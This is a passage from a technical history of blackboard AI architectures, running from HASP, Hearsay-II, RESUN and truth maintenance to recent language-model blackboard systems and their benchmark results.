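MITRE, a non-profit research corporation, ran three experiments between December 1976 and March 1978 to compare the programs with two expert sonar analysts.

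- **Detecting and classifying ships**, using data derived from real ocean events. MITRE concluded that the program's results were comparable to an expert's in a restricted scene and that irrelevant data did not confuse it.
- **Combining several arrays** over a three-hour period. The program understood the scene as well as one analyst and more thoroughly than the other.
- **Working from automatically processed sound.** In HASP, people had identified and described the line segments. SIAP took over that step. Its description of the scene was very similar to the analysts', except that it reported significantly more contacts.

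The additional contacts came from signal-processing software that the sponsor had required the group to use. It broke some wide lines into several narrow ones, which then looked like separate sounds. The group largely fixed this by adding rules that used the rest of the blackboard to decide which lines belonged together. Here the design worked as intended, since knowledge about ships corrected an error made close to the signal.

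The evaluation is stronger than most of its time because an outside organisation ran it. But two analysts are a small sample, and one did worse than the other, so whether the system matched an expert depends on which analyst it is compared with. MITRE published its comparisons in words, without error rates. Nii and colleagues also estimate, but did not measure, that the approach could cut computing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 compared with conventional methods.

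### Partial views of a protein and of moving vehicles

CRYSALIS, another Stanford program of the 1970s, interpreted X-ray data from protein crystals. The data yield a three-dimensional map of electron density, and a chemist has to fit the protein's chain of amino acids into it. CRYSALIS divided its blackboard into two panels, one for features of the map and one for hypotheses about the molecule, and used a layered control scheme similar to HASP's. Separate panels make sense because the data and the answer are different kinds of object, each with its own levels.

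At the University of Massachusetts, Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill studied how blackboard systems could work when no single blackboard held all the evidence. Their Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed simulated a network of computers, each running a complete blackboard system in the style of Hearsay-II. Each computer received sound from its own area and tried to track the vehicles passing through. A vehicle usually crossed several areas, so no computer had data for its whole track.

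The computers sent each other tentative hypotheses without waiting until they were certain, and the receiver could combine these with its own or set them aside. They did not try to keep all their blackboards identical. Two weak partial tracks that met at the boundary between patches could support each other, just as "are any" and "any by Feigenbaum and Feldman" did in Hearsay-II. The computers could also pass on wrong hypotheses, and one that trusted a wrong hypothesis might waste time looking for a vehicle that was not there. The testbed was a simulation for studying how the computers should divide the work and when they should communicate, and nobody meant to field it.

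### General tools

Each of these groups wrote its own blackboard machinery. Nii (1986), in *Blackboard Application Systems, Blackboard Systems and a Knowledge Engineering Perspective*, distinguishes application systems, whose machinery is mixed with knowledge of one problem, from skeletal systems, which supply the machinery and let others add the knowledge. Nii and Nelleke Aiello developed an early skeletal system, AGE ("Attempt to Generalize"), at Stanford between 1977 and 1982, drawing on experience with HASP. It gave programmers a blackboard, a control loop and editors for writing rules, so that a second application would take much less work than the first.

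GBB, the Generic Blackboard framework that Corkill and others built at the University of Massachusetts in 1986, was designed to make blackboards both fast and easy to change. Programmers who wrote a blackboard for one application could make it fast but had to rewrite much of the code whenever its structure changed, while those who used a general database could change the structure easily but had slow searches. GBB separated the description of the blackboard from the code that stored it. Programmers described the levels and how entries should be ordered, wrote the knowledge sources against that description, and could later change the storage method without rewriting the knowledge sources.

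University tools like these were free or inexpensive and came with their source code. According to Corkill, their documentation and support were limited.

### Running blackboards in parallel

Independent knowledge sources look well suited to running at the same time on different processors, and the Carnegie-Mellon group designed Hearsay-II with this in mind. Fennell and Lesser (1975), in *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving*, simulated an early version of Hearsay-II on machines with up to 16 processors, using one spoken sentence and eight knowledge sources.

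| Processors | Speed-up | Share of processor time in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 99% |
| 2 | 1.98 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.84 | 95% |
| 8 | 4.36 | 54% |
| 16 | 4.20 | 26% |

Up to four processors, the speed-up was nearly perfect. Beyond that it stopped, and the sixteen-processor machine did slightly worse than the eight-processor one.

The locks on the blackboard were the main cause, as Erman and Lesser also reported. At most 6 percent of the locks made another program wait, but each wait lasted about two seconds, roughly as long as a knowledge source took to run, because a knowledge source typically locked a whole region of the blackboard when it started and released it only when it finished. When Fennell and Lesser removed the locks, supplied more processors than the system could use and presented the whole sentence at once, the speed-up was about 12. Presenting the sentence at once made little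 difference while the locks were on, raising the number of processors in effective use only from 5.3 to 5.6 in a test with one more knowledge source.

Even the figure of 4.36 overstates the gain from running in parallel, because about half of all the running time went to locking and the other machinery that let programs run side by side. Eight processors would have been only a little more than twice as fast as a single-processor version without this machinery.

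Stanford returned to the question between 1985 and 1990, when machines with many processors were coming onto the market. The group chose radar interpretation as its main problem because earlier systems, including HASP/SIAP, had shown that the blackboard suited this kind of work but that the existing tools were too slow for use in the field. This seems to conflict with MITRE's finding that SIAP ran faster than real time. The results probably differ because MITRE tested a program written for one task, while the Stanford group was judging general tools on larger problems.

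*Expert Systems on Multiprocessor Architectures* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1991) reports on two designs, both tested on a simulated computer. One, CAGE (Concurrent AGE), kept AGE's structure and let the programmer choose which knowledge sources and rules would run at the same time. A programmer could first get the application running one step at a time, then add parallelism gradually. CAGE did not run much faster, because every change still had to pass through one queue of events and one scheduler.

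The reason is Amdahl's law. If some fraction of a program has to run one step at a time, adding processors can speed up the whole program by at most one divided by that fraction. If a scheduler that had to run this way took up a tenth of the running time, the program could run at most 10 times faster. The control component that the 1987 workshop treated as inherent in a blackboard system therefore also kept CAGE slow.

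Poligon, which had no central scheduler, gained what Feigenbaum and colleagues call "significant" speed-up. To get coherent answers, the designers gave each entry its own goals and a way to measure how well it was doing, so that it accepted only changes that improved it. The entries moved step by step towards a good overall solution, and the results were consistent with one another. Some decisions, such as when to create a new entry, still needed wider coordination.

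Across the project, speed-ups of about ten took considerable programming effort. A hundredfold speed-up was very difficult for a single problem but possible when the program had many similar problems to work on, such as many aircraft. A thousandfold speed-up was not achievable. The best result was a speed-up of about 100 on 100 processors, for a program that matched radar reports to aircraft. The group wrote that program directly in a lower-level language because simulating it in Poligon would have taken too long. Moving one existing radar program to a parallel machine took 18 months, when they had expected it to take a couple.

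Rice, who designed Poligon, admitted that blackboard systems were less parallel than the group had first thought. He warned against choosing a design because it resembles the way people imagine experts working together. He still knew of no better model for the purpose, but said that few people had tried any others.

### The Hubble pipeline

One descendant did go into service, after dropping much of the original design. The Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore turns signals from the Hubble Space Telescope into data that astronomers can use. Its first software for this had a controller that sent a message to each program in turn. If one of those programs failed, the state of the whole system became uncertain. The software also ran on a single machine, although the institute had more than 30 workstations.

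In *The OPUS Pipeline*, Rose describes the replacement, which used the computers' ordinary file system as a blackboard. For each observation, the system created an empty file whose name recorded when processing began, which observation it was, and how far the work had got. Progress was shown by a string of letters, one for each step, with C for completed, W for waiting and P for in progress. A string beginning "CCW" means that the first two steps are done and the third can start.

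A program that performs the third step keeps checking the directory for names with that pattern. When it finds one, it tries to rename the file, changing the W to a P. If another copy of the program has already renamed the file, the attempt fails and the program looks for a different one. Since only one rename can succeed, the file system handles the locking that caused so much trouble in the Hearsay-II simulation. When the step is finished, the program changes the P to a C and puts a W in the next position, or in several positions if several programs can work on the data at the same time.

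No program depends on which machines the others are on or how many copies are running. An operator can start another copy on an idle workstation, and adding a step requires little more than a small text file listing what triggers it and what it triggers next.

Hearsay-II's designers had abandoned constant checking as wasteful, but it worked here because each program did a great deal of processing between checks. Rose jokes that the programs were large-grained enough to approach "boulder size". This fits the Hearsay-II group's rule of thumb that a blackboard is worthwhile for large pieces of work.

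Rose calls OPUS a blackboard system, but it has no competing hypotheses and no credibility ratings. Its steps run in a fixed order, with no controller to choose among them. Rose defends the label by citing Nii's view that the model does not require a separate control component. By the 1987 workshop's definition, OPUS is a pipeline with a shared store. Rose concedes that without a controller, work piles up undetected by the other programs if one program is absent, and a badly written set of triggers could send an observation in a loop. The institute wrote a separate program to catch such loops in advance and a monitor to look for broken links.

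### Why adoption stayed small

By 1991 the blackboard approach had spread to machine vision, scheduling, process control and many other fields, but few applications were in routine use. Corkill described one in detail, an adviser for the operators of a phosphorus furnace. FMC, a chemicals and machinery company, began developing it with Cimflex Teknowledge in 1985. The furnace responds slowly and unpredictably to changes in its settings, and the quality of its output had depended heavily on who was running it. The adviser assessed the furnace's state and recommended what to do. FMC called the savings significant but published no figures, and it planned to install the adviser on three more furnaces.

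The most common complaint was that blackboard systems were slow. Dodhiawala and colleagues record that Corkill opened a session at the 1987 workshop by listing the criticisms. Some critics thought the systems too slow for tasks with deadlines, others too slow for anything except prototypes, and a few too slow to be useful at all. The reply was that current systems were fast enough, and that better databases, better control knowledge, parallel processors and special hardware could make them faster.

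This reply was hard to test at the time. The panel agreed that the field had no accepted way of measuring performance, and the speakers had different ideas of what to measure, from the fastest solution to the best answer in the time available. Since then, experiments on BB1 have supported the point about control knowledge, but Stanford's results showed that parallel processors would help less than people had hoped. Rice thought that even if Hearsay-II had made no errors, it would have run at least ten times too slowly for practical use on the machines of its day.

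In 1989 Lee Erman, one of Hearsay-II's designers, offered two explanations that had little to do with speed. One was that a blackboard is worthwhile only for complex applications, because a small problem doesn't need a dozen independent specialists or a scheduler to choose among them. Complex applications take years to build, so on this view the field was too young to have many systems in use. Corkill agreed, and in 1991 expected a number of applications to be deployed within a year.

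Corkill added three reasons: a lack of commercial software for building blackboard systems, a shortage of people with experience of building them, and a "myth" that they were too slow or too hard to develop. He traced all three to early developers having to write everything from scratch. Many cut corners to get a prototype running, which made their systems slow. He argued that the slowness came from poor implementations and was not inherent in the design.

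Corkill had a commercial interest in this account. He was a founder of Blackboard Technology Group, which sold blackboard software and services, and his article recommended buying commercial tools as the quickest way to start. That does not make him wrong, and he had built more blackboard software than almost anyone. But AGE had been available for about a decade and GBB for five years, so anyone willing to use a university's software already had less need to start from scratch. The lack of tools probably explains some of the slow adoption, but not most of it.

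Erman's other explanation was that people use a blackboard to find out how to solve a problem and then rewrite the application without it, which was close to the lesson the Hearsay-II group had drawn from Harpy. Corkill confirmed that some developers had done exactly this, and said that using a blackboard had helped them discover they didn't need one. He thought other applications would keep their blackboards, either because they had to decide what to do as they went along or because separate knowledge sources were easier to maintain.

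If Erman was right, a count of the systems in daily use underestimates how useful the blackboard design was, because it leaves out every program that began as a blackboard system and ended up with a different design. Corkill does not say how many such programs there were.

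## Rating and revising hypotheses

A program that keeps its blackboard has a record of its conclusions so far and how strongly it rates each one. That record might be called a set of beliefs. Erman and colleagues define the credibility of a hypothesis as the likelihood that it is correct, so a rating of 97 for "are" seems to mean that the speaker almost certainly said "are".

The ratings in the traced Hearsay-II sentence can't be read as probabilities. For the stretch of sound just before "Feigenbaum", the blackboard held "by" at 80, "about" at 75, "not" at 75 and "cite" at 70. These words overlap in time and at most one of them can be right, so their probabilities could add up to no more than 100 percent, but the ratings add up to 300. Erman and colleagues describe the scale as arbitrary, and Hearsay-II used it to rank hypotheses against one another. The system came closest to holding a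 belief at the end of a run, when it accepted one sentence and answered the question. HASP's "current best hypothesis" was more like a belief throughout, because the program settled on one grouping of the sounds and went on working from it.

### How Hearsay-II computed its ratings

Word ratings started from the scores that each segment of sound received against the 98 speech-sound labels. These scores were estimated probabilities, and a word's rating depended on the best match between them and any of the word's possible pronunciations.

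After each change, the rating source recalculated the hypothesis's rating from information that other sources had left on it. Changes also passed up the links to every larger hypothesis that contained the altered one.

The system rated phrases using the ratings of their words. An average weighted by duration reproduces several of the figures in the trace. For example, "Feigenbaum" (80, lasting 0.78 seconds) and "and Feldman" (90, lasting 0.80 seconds) average 85, the rating the phrase received. The same formula gives 82 for "are any", which the system rated 86, so the real calculation must have included something else. But the approximation is close enough to show how a change in one word's rating would affect the phrases containing it. If new evidence cut "Feigenbaum" from 80 to 60, "Feigenbaum and Feldman" would fall from 85 to 75, and "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" from 84 to 76.

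Averaging can lower a hypothesis's rating even when every added word is right. As the correct sentence grew backwards from "and Feldman", its rating fell from 90 to 85, 84 and 82. In the designers' experience, a phrase of several words is more credible than the single words in it. So the rating tended to fall as the likelihood rose, which helps explain why the scheduler had to give separate credit for length.

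Some evidence led the system to reject a hypothesis outright. One of the four starting fragments in the trace was "eight", rated 85. The grammar allowed only "seven" before it, and "seven" did not match the sound, so the system marked the phrase "rejected", even though "nine" had matched well after it. If every phrase built on a word sequence failed, the system rejected the sequence too, which triggered the source that proposed sequences to look for others.

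The fragments that the stopping source discarded after the first complete sentence, by contrast, had not failed any test.

### Calibrated ratings

A rating system has to combine numbers when several sources rate the same hypothesis and when several lower-level hypotheses support a higher-level one. Erman and colleagues call Hearsay-II's methods for both "ad hoc". The programmers had formulas that worked tolerably well, but no theory of how a rating of 80 from one source compared with a rating of 80 from another.

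For HWIM, BBN ran each knowledge source on test data and used statistics on its performance to calibrate that source's ratings. The ratings were then combined by Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for updating a belief on new evidence.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Suppose test data show that a source gives a score of about 70 four times as often to words the speaker said as to words the speaker did not say. Such a score multiplies the odds that the speaker said the word by 4. If the odds were even beforehand, they are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. A second, independent source with equally strong evidence for the word raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent.

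Calibration suits a system whose parts change, because a programmer can add a source, measure it, and combine its ratings with those of the other sources using the same rule. A blackboard system therefore needs calibration more than HWIM did.

However, the statistics hold only under conditions like those in which they were collected. Hearsay-II's phrase mergers, for example, succeeded 80 percent of the time with its easier grammar but only about 35 percent of the time with more complex ones. A designer who had calibrated the mergers on the easier grammar would have trusted them far too much on the harder ones. Erman and colleagues report no experiment comparing the two ways of combining ratings within one system, so it is unclear how much accuracy the ad hoc formulas lost.

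### Counting evidence twice

The figure of 94 percent is right only if the two sources are independent. Suppose one source identifies the syllable and another matches the whole word, and both favour "tell" over "till" because of the same tenth of a second of vowel. This is one piece of evidence, so the answer should be 80 percent. A program that multiplies the odds twice gets 94 percent, cutting its estimated chance of error from one in five to about one in seventeen without any new information.

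Sources usually overlap only in part, so the second source's multiplier should be how strongly its report favours the hypothesis given the first source's report. If that is 1.5 to 1, the combined odds are 6 to 1, or a probability of 86 percent. Finding this multiplier means measuring the sources together, which gives up some of the independence that made them attractive.

Hearsay-II had this overlap, since its syllable classes came from the same segments that the word matcher used. It avoided the error at that point because it rated each word by its match with the segments and used the syllables mainly to pick candidates.

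Feedback between levels could do more damage. Erman and colleagues wanted hypotheses to gain credibility from others that fitted with them. But if a word raises the rating of a phrase and the phrase then raises the rating of the word, the same sound can be counted as evidence repeatedly. If each pass multiplied the odds by 4, three more passes would raise a probability of 80 percent to 99.6 percent. The 1975 design kept separate ratings, so a program could avoid this by passing upwards only the support that had come from below.

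The danger of counting evidence twice is greater when several computers each have a blackboard, as in the vehicle-tracking network. One computer may send a tentative track to its neighbour, which combines it with its own data and sends back a stronger version. If the first computer treats the reply as new evidence, it counts its own data again. Carver (1995) puts evidence that rests on another agent's information in a separate category, "external evidence", so that an agent can distinguish it from evidence from its own sensors.

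Cohen thought that researchers on uncertainty were paying too much attention to the arithmetic. In his view, a good strategy for choosing the next action should work however a program combines evidence, even if the independence assumption is somewhat violated. That is reasonable for choosing actions, because a moderate error in a rating may not change which action ranks highest. Such an error is more likely to matter when the program has to decide whether a rating is high enough to stop.

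### Keeping the reasons

Another group of researchers recorded why a program held each belief. Jon Doyle developed this method at MIT in the 1970s. McAllester's *Truth Maintenance* (1990) describes his thesis as the source of the truth maintenance system, a separate module that manages a problem-solving program's beliefs. Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) explains that the module uses the recorded justifications to update the whole set of beliefs when the program retracts a hypothesis, and to trace any belief back to its underlying assumptions.

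Here is a simplified version of HASP's reasoning about Vessel-1, with the reasons written out:

| Line | Belief | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shaft sound and the propeller sound come from one ship | assumption |
| 2 | The two sounds have the ratio typical of a Cherry-class ship | measurement |
| 3 | The ship is a Cherry | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The other sounds of a Cherry should appear | line 3 |

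Suppose the program gives up line 1. The module looks for beliefs that cite it and finds line 3, which has no other reason, so line 3 goes "out". Line 4 loses its only reason and goes out as well. Line 2 stays "in" because the measurement does not depend on the assumption. If an intelligence report later places a Cherry at that spot, line 3 gains a new reason and comes back in, and line 4 returns with it, without the program repeating any inference. "Out" means only that the program has no current reason for the belief, not that it has a reason to think the belief false.

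Reasons also help when beliefs conflict. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) gives a puzzle with three unknowns, *x*, *y* and *z*, each of which is 0 or 1. Each choice requires a slow calculation, and neighbouring results must differ. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which returns to the most recent choice after a failure, takes 14. But when *x* = 0 and *y* = 0 conflict, changing *z* cannot help. With recorded reasons, the program can go straight back to a choice that caused the conflict and keep results it has already calculated. This cuts the 14 calculations to six, two for each unknown. The module also stores the conflicting pair so that the program never tries it again.

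A system like Doyle's keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time. To consider a rival interpretation, the program has to take some beliefs out and bring others in. De Kleer found this too restrictive. His program for finding faults in electronic circuits began by assuming that every component worked, and it had to hold contradictory predictions at the same time to identify which components they implicated.

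His own system labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. In the ship example, "the ship is a Cherry" would carry the label {one ship}, and "a second vessel is present" would carry {two ships}. The system records that these two assumptions cannot hold together, but keeps both conclusions. To find what follows from "two ships", it checks which labels that assumption satisfies. It doesn't have to retract anything, and a contradiction affects only the beliefs that need both assumptions.

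This resembles competing hypotheses on Hearsay-II's blackboard, but it records more exactly which conclusions are compatible. The labels would also expose double counting, because two arguments for "tell" that rest on the same vowel would both lead back to it. But neither kind of truth maintenance has degrees of belief, so neither can express that "tell" is only slightly more likely than "till". De Kleer recommends his system for tasks where a program must explore a reasonable fraction of the possible solutions, whereas Hearsay-II succeeded without exploring most of its possible sentences.

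### Truth maintenance on a blackboard

The links on a blackboard connect a hypothesis to its supports, which is part of what truth maintenance requires. Hearsay-III went further by letting a program divide its blackboard into alternative contexts, one for each option in a choice, much as de Kleer's system keeps rival sets of assumptions.

Full truth maintenance requires more of the knowledge sources, because the module can withdraw a conclusion only if the source that drew it has reported everything the conclusion rests on. De Kleer therefore proposed a strict protocol under which the problem solver must report every control decision to the module. A Hearsay-II knowledge source could search the blackboard freely and consult its own private tables. If it failed to report some of the support for a conclusion, a truth maintenance module would keep the conclusion even after that support was withdrawn.

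Timing is also a problem, because a rule that failed under one set of assumptions may succeed under another, and it is hard to tell which rules will. De Kleer notes that most programs run the rules again, which repeats some of the work the module was supposed to save. The problem also arose outside blackboard systems. *(A)TMS in Expert Systems* (Paulokat, 1992), the introduction to a workshop on the subject, contrasts the method's great potential in theory with the many problems people had in joining it to a working problem solver.

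### RESUN and the reasons for doubt

Norman Carver and Victor Lesser, who had helped to design Hearsay-II, built a system called RESUN that records why a hypothesis is still uncertain. *A New Framework for Sensor Interpretation* applies RESUN to simulated aircraft monitoring, where a program has to combine acoustic and radar data into positions, positions into tracks, and tracks into missions.

A single rating doesn't give the control component enough information to choose its next step. Suppose, for illustration, that two tracks are both rated 50 out of 100. The program has found only a few positions along the first, and all of them fit. It has found every position along the second, but the signals could be ghosts, meaning signals with no aircraft behind them. The program should look for more positions along the first track, but for the second it should test the ghost explanation, because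 more positions wouldn't help.

RESUN attaches symbolic statements to the hypothesis instead. These are some of its main types:

| Source of uncertainty | Example for a track | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial evidence | Data cover only part of the route | Look for more positions |
| Possible alternative explanation | The signals might be ghosts | Build the ghost explanation and test it |
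| Alternative version | The track fits either an attack or a reconnaissance mission | Find evidence against one mission |
| Negative evidence | No signal where there should be one | Check whether the sensor could have missed it |
| Uncertain constraint | The aircraft's identity is too vague for a test | Narrow down the identity |

Different versions of a track belong to one hypothesis. The program can therefore have strong evidence that an aircraft is there but weak evidence about which aircraft it is or what it is doing. Most blackboard systems stored these versions as separate hypotheses and so lost the connection between them.

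Carver and Lesser describe how the statements can guide a search. The program's goal is to increase its confidence in Track 1, and it finds that the main problem is a rival, Track 2, which explains some of the same data. It then examines Track 2 and finds that the rest of Track 2's data might come from a ghost, so it builds the ghost hypothesis and tries to confirm it. If it succeeds, Track 2 becomes less likely and Track 1 more likely, although the program has gathered no further data in favour of Track 1.

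Differential diagnosis is the method doctors use to rule out other diseases that would produce the same symptoms. The designers of Hearsay-II had expected blackboard systems to be good at ruling out competing hypotheses in this way, because the hypotheses sit side by side on the blackboard. According to Carver and Lesser, such systems had in practice relied on collecting more support for a promising hypothesis. Even complete support cannot prove a hypothesis if something else would explain all of the same data.

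RESUN still uses numbers, but calculates them from the statements when it needs them. Its summary has an overall rating and a breakdown of how much each type of uncertainty contributes, so the program can distinguish a track with little evidence from one with evidence against it. Carver and Lesser rejected general rules for combining evidence, such as Bayes' theorem and Dempster's rule, because the pieces of evidence for an interpretation are often not independent. RESUN instead uses formulas that can allow for this, but someone has to write them for each new task.

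A planner turns the statements into goals and the goals into actions. Carver and Lesser (1993), in *A Planner for the Control of Problem-Solving Systems*, point out another weakness of using a single rating to choose actions. If the top-rated choice fails, the program will usually try the next highest, but that choice may owe its rating to the same mistaken factor, and the program can't tell from the number alone. RESUN's planner keeps the goals behind each choice and can postpone a decision until it has gathered the information to make it.

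Another limitation is that ratings cover only hypotheses the program has already formed. A program with three well-rated tracks may have missed a fourth aircraft in an area it never examined. RESUN therefore records unexamined regions and unexplained data, and uses this record in deciding when to stop.

Carver and Lesser used the planner for the aircraft simulation and for a system that interprets household sounds. They report that the more elaborate strategies improved performance significantly, even after the overhead of planning. They also built RESUN, so these are not independent results. The gains depend on both the recorded reasons and the strategies people wrote for RESUN, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

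### Bayesian blackboards

A Bayesian network is a principled way to avoid counting evidence twice. It is a diagram of the quantities in a problem, with links showing which depend directly on which, and a table of probabilities for each quantity. If two reports depend on the same vowel, the network has a single node for that vowel, and the calculation gives 80 percent for "tell" no matter how many reports rely on it.

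Carver and Lesser objected that such networks apply directly only when someone can list all the possible answers beforehand. A doctor can often choose from a known list of diseases, but in aircraft monitoring no one can know every possible track in advance, or even how many aircraft there will be.

Later researchers answered this by having the knowledge sources build the network on the blackboard as they went. In the early 2000s Paul Cohen, Charles Sutton and others built such a system, AIID, for military analysis. Its knowledge sources add fragments of a network as data arrive, and the system calculates probabilities over whatever it has assembled. The sources no longer need their own formulas for combining ratings, and the program doesn't have to consider every possible model from the start. AIID showed that opportunistic control and probability calculations can work together.

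The network prevents double counting only if its links show which reports share a cause. If two knowledge sources add reports from the same sensor, and neither adds the sensor as a common cause, the calculation will treat the reports as independent and return 94 percent.

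## Blackboard systems built from language models

Corkill's specialists needed a common notation, which language models have because they all read and write ordinary prose. Since 2025, several groups have built blackboard systems whose knowledge sources are language models with different instructions. The groups measure computing in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and an agent uses many tokens to read a long blackboard.

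### A panel of role-playing models

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, describe a system that answers exam questions. (LLM stands for large language model.) It works in this order:

1. A model reads the question and writes short descriptions of several experts who might help with it.
2. These experts join five permanent agents: a planner, a decider, a critic, a conflict-resolver and a cleaner. The program gives each agent one of two base models at random, Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen-2.5-72B.
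3. The control unit, which is also a language model, reads the question, the blackboard and the descriptions of the agents, and picks the agents for this round.
4. Each chosen agent receives the whole blackboard as its prompt and adds a message to it.
5. The cycle repeats until the decider judges that the blackboard holds enough for an answer, or until four rounds have passed. In a second version, all the agents propose an answer at the end, and the system takes the one most similar to the others.

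Three of the permanent agents maintain the blackboard's contents. The critic points out errors and makes the agents that wrote them reconsider. The conflict-resolver looks for messages that contradict one another and sends their writers to a private part of the blackboard to discuss the contradiction before each writes a new public message. The cleaner deletes useless or redundant messages, which are then lost because the agents keep no memory of their own.

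The blackboard architecture dates from the mid-1970s, when Hearsay-II and HASP were both running. Han and Zhang credit it to Barbara Hayes-Roth and date it to 1985, but her paper of that year introduced BB1, a later blackboard system.

Like Hearsay-II, the system chooses each step from the current state of the solution, but its blackboard is a flat list of messages, without levels, ratings or links from a conclusion to its support. Hearsay-II kept competing hypotheses such as "till" and "tell" until later evidence could decide between them, whereas the conflict-resolver calls for a discussion as soon as it detects a contradiction. Waiting may have little benefit on an exam question, where no later evidence will arrive, but resolving contradictions immediately would be risky in a task like HASP's.

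These are percentages of correct answers. ChatEval is a system in which several models debate, and "Qwen alone" is a single model told to reason step by step.

| Test | Blackboard | ChatEval | Qwen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 93.4 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 54.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| BBH (reasoning about dates) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
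| MATH (competition mathematics) | 72.8 | 70.2 | 76.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| Average | 81.7 | 80.6 | 80.1 |

The blackboard system had the best average, but its lead over Qwen on its own came almost entirely from GPQA-Diamond, where it got 18 more of the 198 questions right. On the other five tests, the blackboard system averaged 87.2 and Qwen averaged 87.1.

The lead also depends on the base model. When every agent ran on Qwen, the system scored higher than Qwen alone on both mathematics tests (78.6 against 76.4 percent on MATH). When every agent ran on Llama, it scored lower than Llama alone on both (58.4 against 62.2 percent on MATH). Mixing the two models therefore probably explains why the main system trailed Qwen there.

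Both models date from 2024 and are now several generations old. In a November 2026 experiment, four copies of a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 90.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond using a blackboard. The older systems' scores are therefore weak evidence of how much a blackboard would improve a current model.

Han and Zhang also ran the system without its control unit, letting the agents decide whether to respond. Accuracy barely changed on the three tests they ran, but the system used 3 to 4.5 times as many tokens. The control unit thus saved computation, as Hearsay-II's scheduler did, but that scheduler also improved accuracy. In another experiment, the cleaner marked redundant messages instead of deleting them, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points. This is weak evidence for deletion, because on GPQA-Diamond the drop was a single question.

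Each of Hearsay-II's knowledge sources held knowledge that the others lacked. Expert agents that share a base model have the same training, so their expertise is less independent. Describing an agent as a chemist may draw out different parts of what the model learned, but it doesn't add any knowledge of chemistry.

### Helpers that volunteer for requests

In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), the agents hold different information. The system, from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, answers questions whose data must be found in a large, untidy collection of files. Answering one question, for example, requires patients' ages from one spreadsheet and a protein score from another.

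Before any questions arrive, a model groups the files by name. A file agent for each group then inspects some or all of its files and works out how to load and process them. Another helper can search the web. When a question arrives, a main agent plans, writes and runs code, and posts a request on the blackboard when it needs something. Each helper reads the request and decides whether it can contribute. In one example, three of eight helpers replied, and together they covered all the files the question required. The main agent can take up to ten actions before it has to finish.

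The requests resemble the goal entries that Erman and Lesser proposed for Hearsay-II. Otherwise the system has little in common with a blackboard, and is closer to a call for tenders than to specialists adding to a shared solution. The helpers write their replies on a second board that only the main agent can read, so they don't influence one another. The solution develops in the main agent's own history, which the helpers cannot see or build on.

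The main rival in the tests is a "master-slave" version with the same main agent and helpers, in which the main agent calls a helper by name and assigns it a task. This is a better comparison than most because the two versions are designed to differ only in how helpers are chosen. Averaged over three benchmarks, the blackboard version scored higher with all four base models, including 28.5 percent against 24.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.4 against 27.6 with Claude 4 Opus. The reported gains over the best rival range from 13 to 57 percent, but the top figure comes from the weakest model, whose score rose from 5.0 to 7.9.

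The blackboard version was also slightly better at finding the right files. Its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the needed files and penalises wrong ones, was 0.56 against 0.51. The version with assigned tasks found files more accurately on legal and wildfire questions, though.

Salemi and colleagues argue that volunteering helps most when there are many files, because no main agent can have complete information about what every helper holds. They report a gain of 211 percent on astronomy questions, which drew on 1,556 files. However, the scores they give rise from a very low 8.5 percent to 18.0 percent, a gain of 112 percent.

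The blackboard version took about the same time per question, because the helpers work in parallel, but it cost 1.8 times as much. Checking triggers took Hearsay-II little computation, but here every helper has to run a language model to find out whether a request concerns it, which probably explains some of the extra cost. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the main agent was bad at picking helpers or consulted too few. A version that sent each request to every helper by name would distinguish between these explanations.

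### Rival strategies in competitive programming

ARIADNE, which Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) built to solve programming-contest problems, keeps more of the original design. Its blackboard has four sections:

- **Problem model:** the limits on inputs and running time, the required output, and a checklist of awkward cases. The system fixes this section at the start so that later steps cannot quietly change it.
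- **Strategy hypotheses:** several competing algorithms, each with an estimate of its running time, its risks and a priority weight.
- **Counterexamples and tests:** inputs that made earlier programs fail.
- **Patches and repairs:** proposed changes, with notes on when each applies and which others it conflicts with.

Five agents read and write these sections. They propose strategies, write code, invent tests, score programs and repair them.

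The control component is Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of possible moves and spends more effort on branches that have done well. Each node of the tree holds a draft program and a blackboard. After testing a draft, the system gives it a reward that is 60 percent correctness, 20 percent speed and 20 percent code quality. It then chooses where to continue by giving each branch a score:

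average reward + *C* × √(ln(visits to the parent + 1) ÷ visits to the branch)

Suppose the parent has had 10 visits and *C* is 1. A branch with an average reward of 0.6 after seven visits scores about 1.19, while a branch with 0.4 after two visits scores about 1.50, so the system will usually try the second branch next. Hearsay-II's scheduler had no term that favored less explored branches and relied on the policy sources to widen a stalled search.

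Wei and colleagues compared ARIADNE with three other multi-agent programs on four benchmarks, using four base models. ARIADNE did best in all 16 combinations of benchmark and model, solving an average of 29.7 percent of problems, compared with 17.7 percent for CodeSim, the next best program. On 26 problems from two recent contests, ARIADNE solved seven on the first attempt and CodeSim solved three.

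However, on the four benchmarks with GPT-4o, ARIADNE used 1.9 to 2.5 times as many tokens as CodeSim, and 6 to 14 percent more per solved problem. The contest results suggest that extra attempts alone would not have let CodeSim catch up. Its first three attempts together solved six of the 26 problems, one fewer than ARIADNE solved with a single attempt at each. The sample is small, and Wei and colleagues do not report how many tokens either program used in the contests.

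Their other experiment replaced the tree search and kept everything else. On the CodeContests benchmark, with GPT-4o as the base model, the results were:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| ARIADNE with tree search | 46.7% |
| ARIADNE with breadth-first search | 41.2% |
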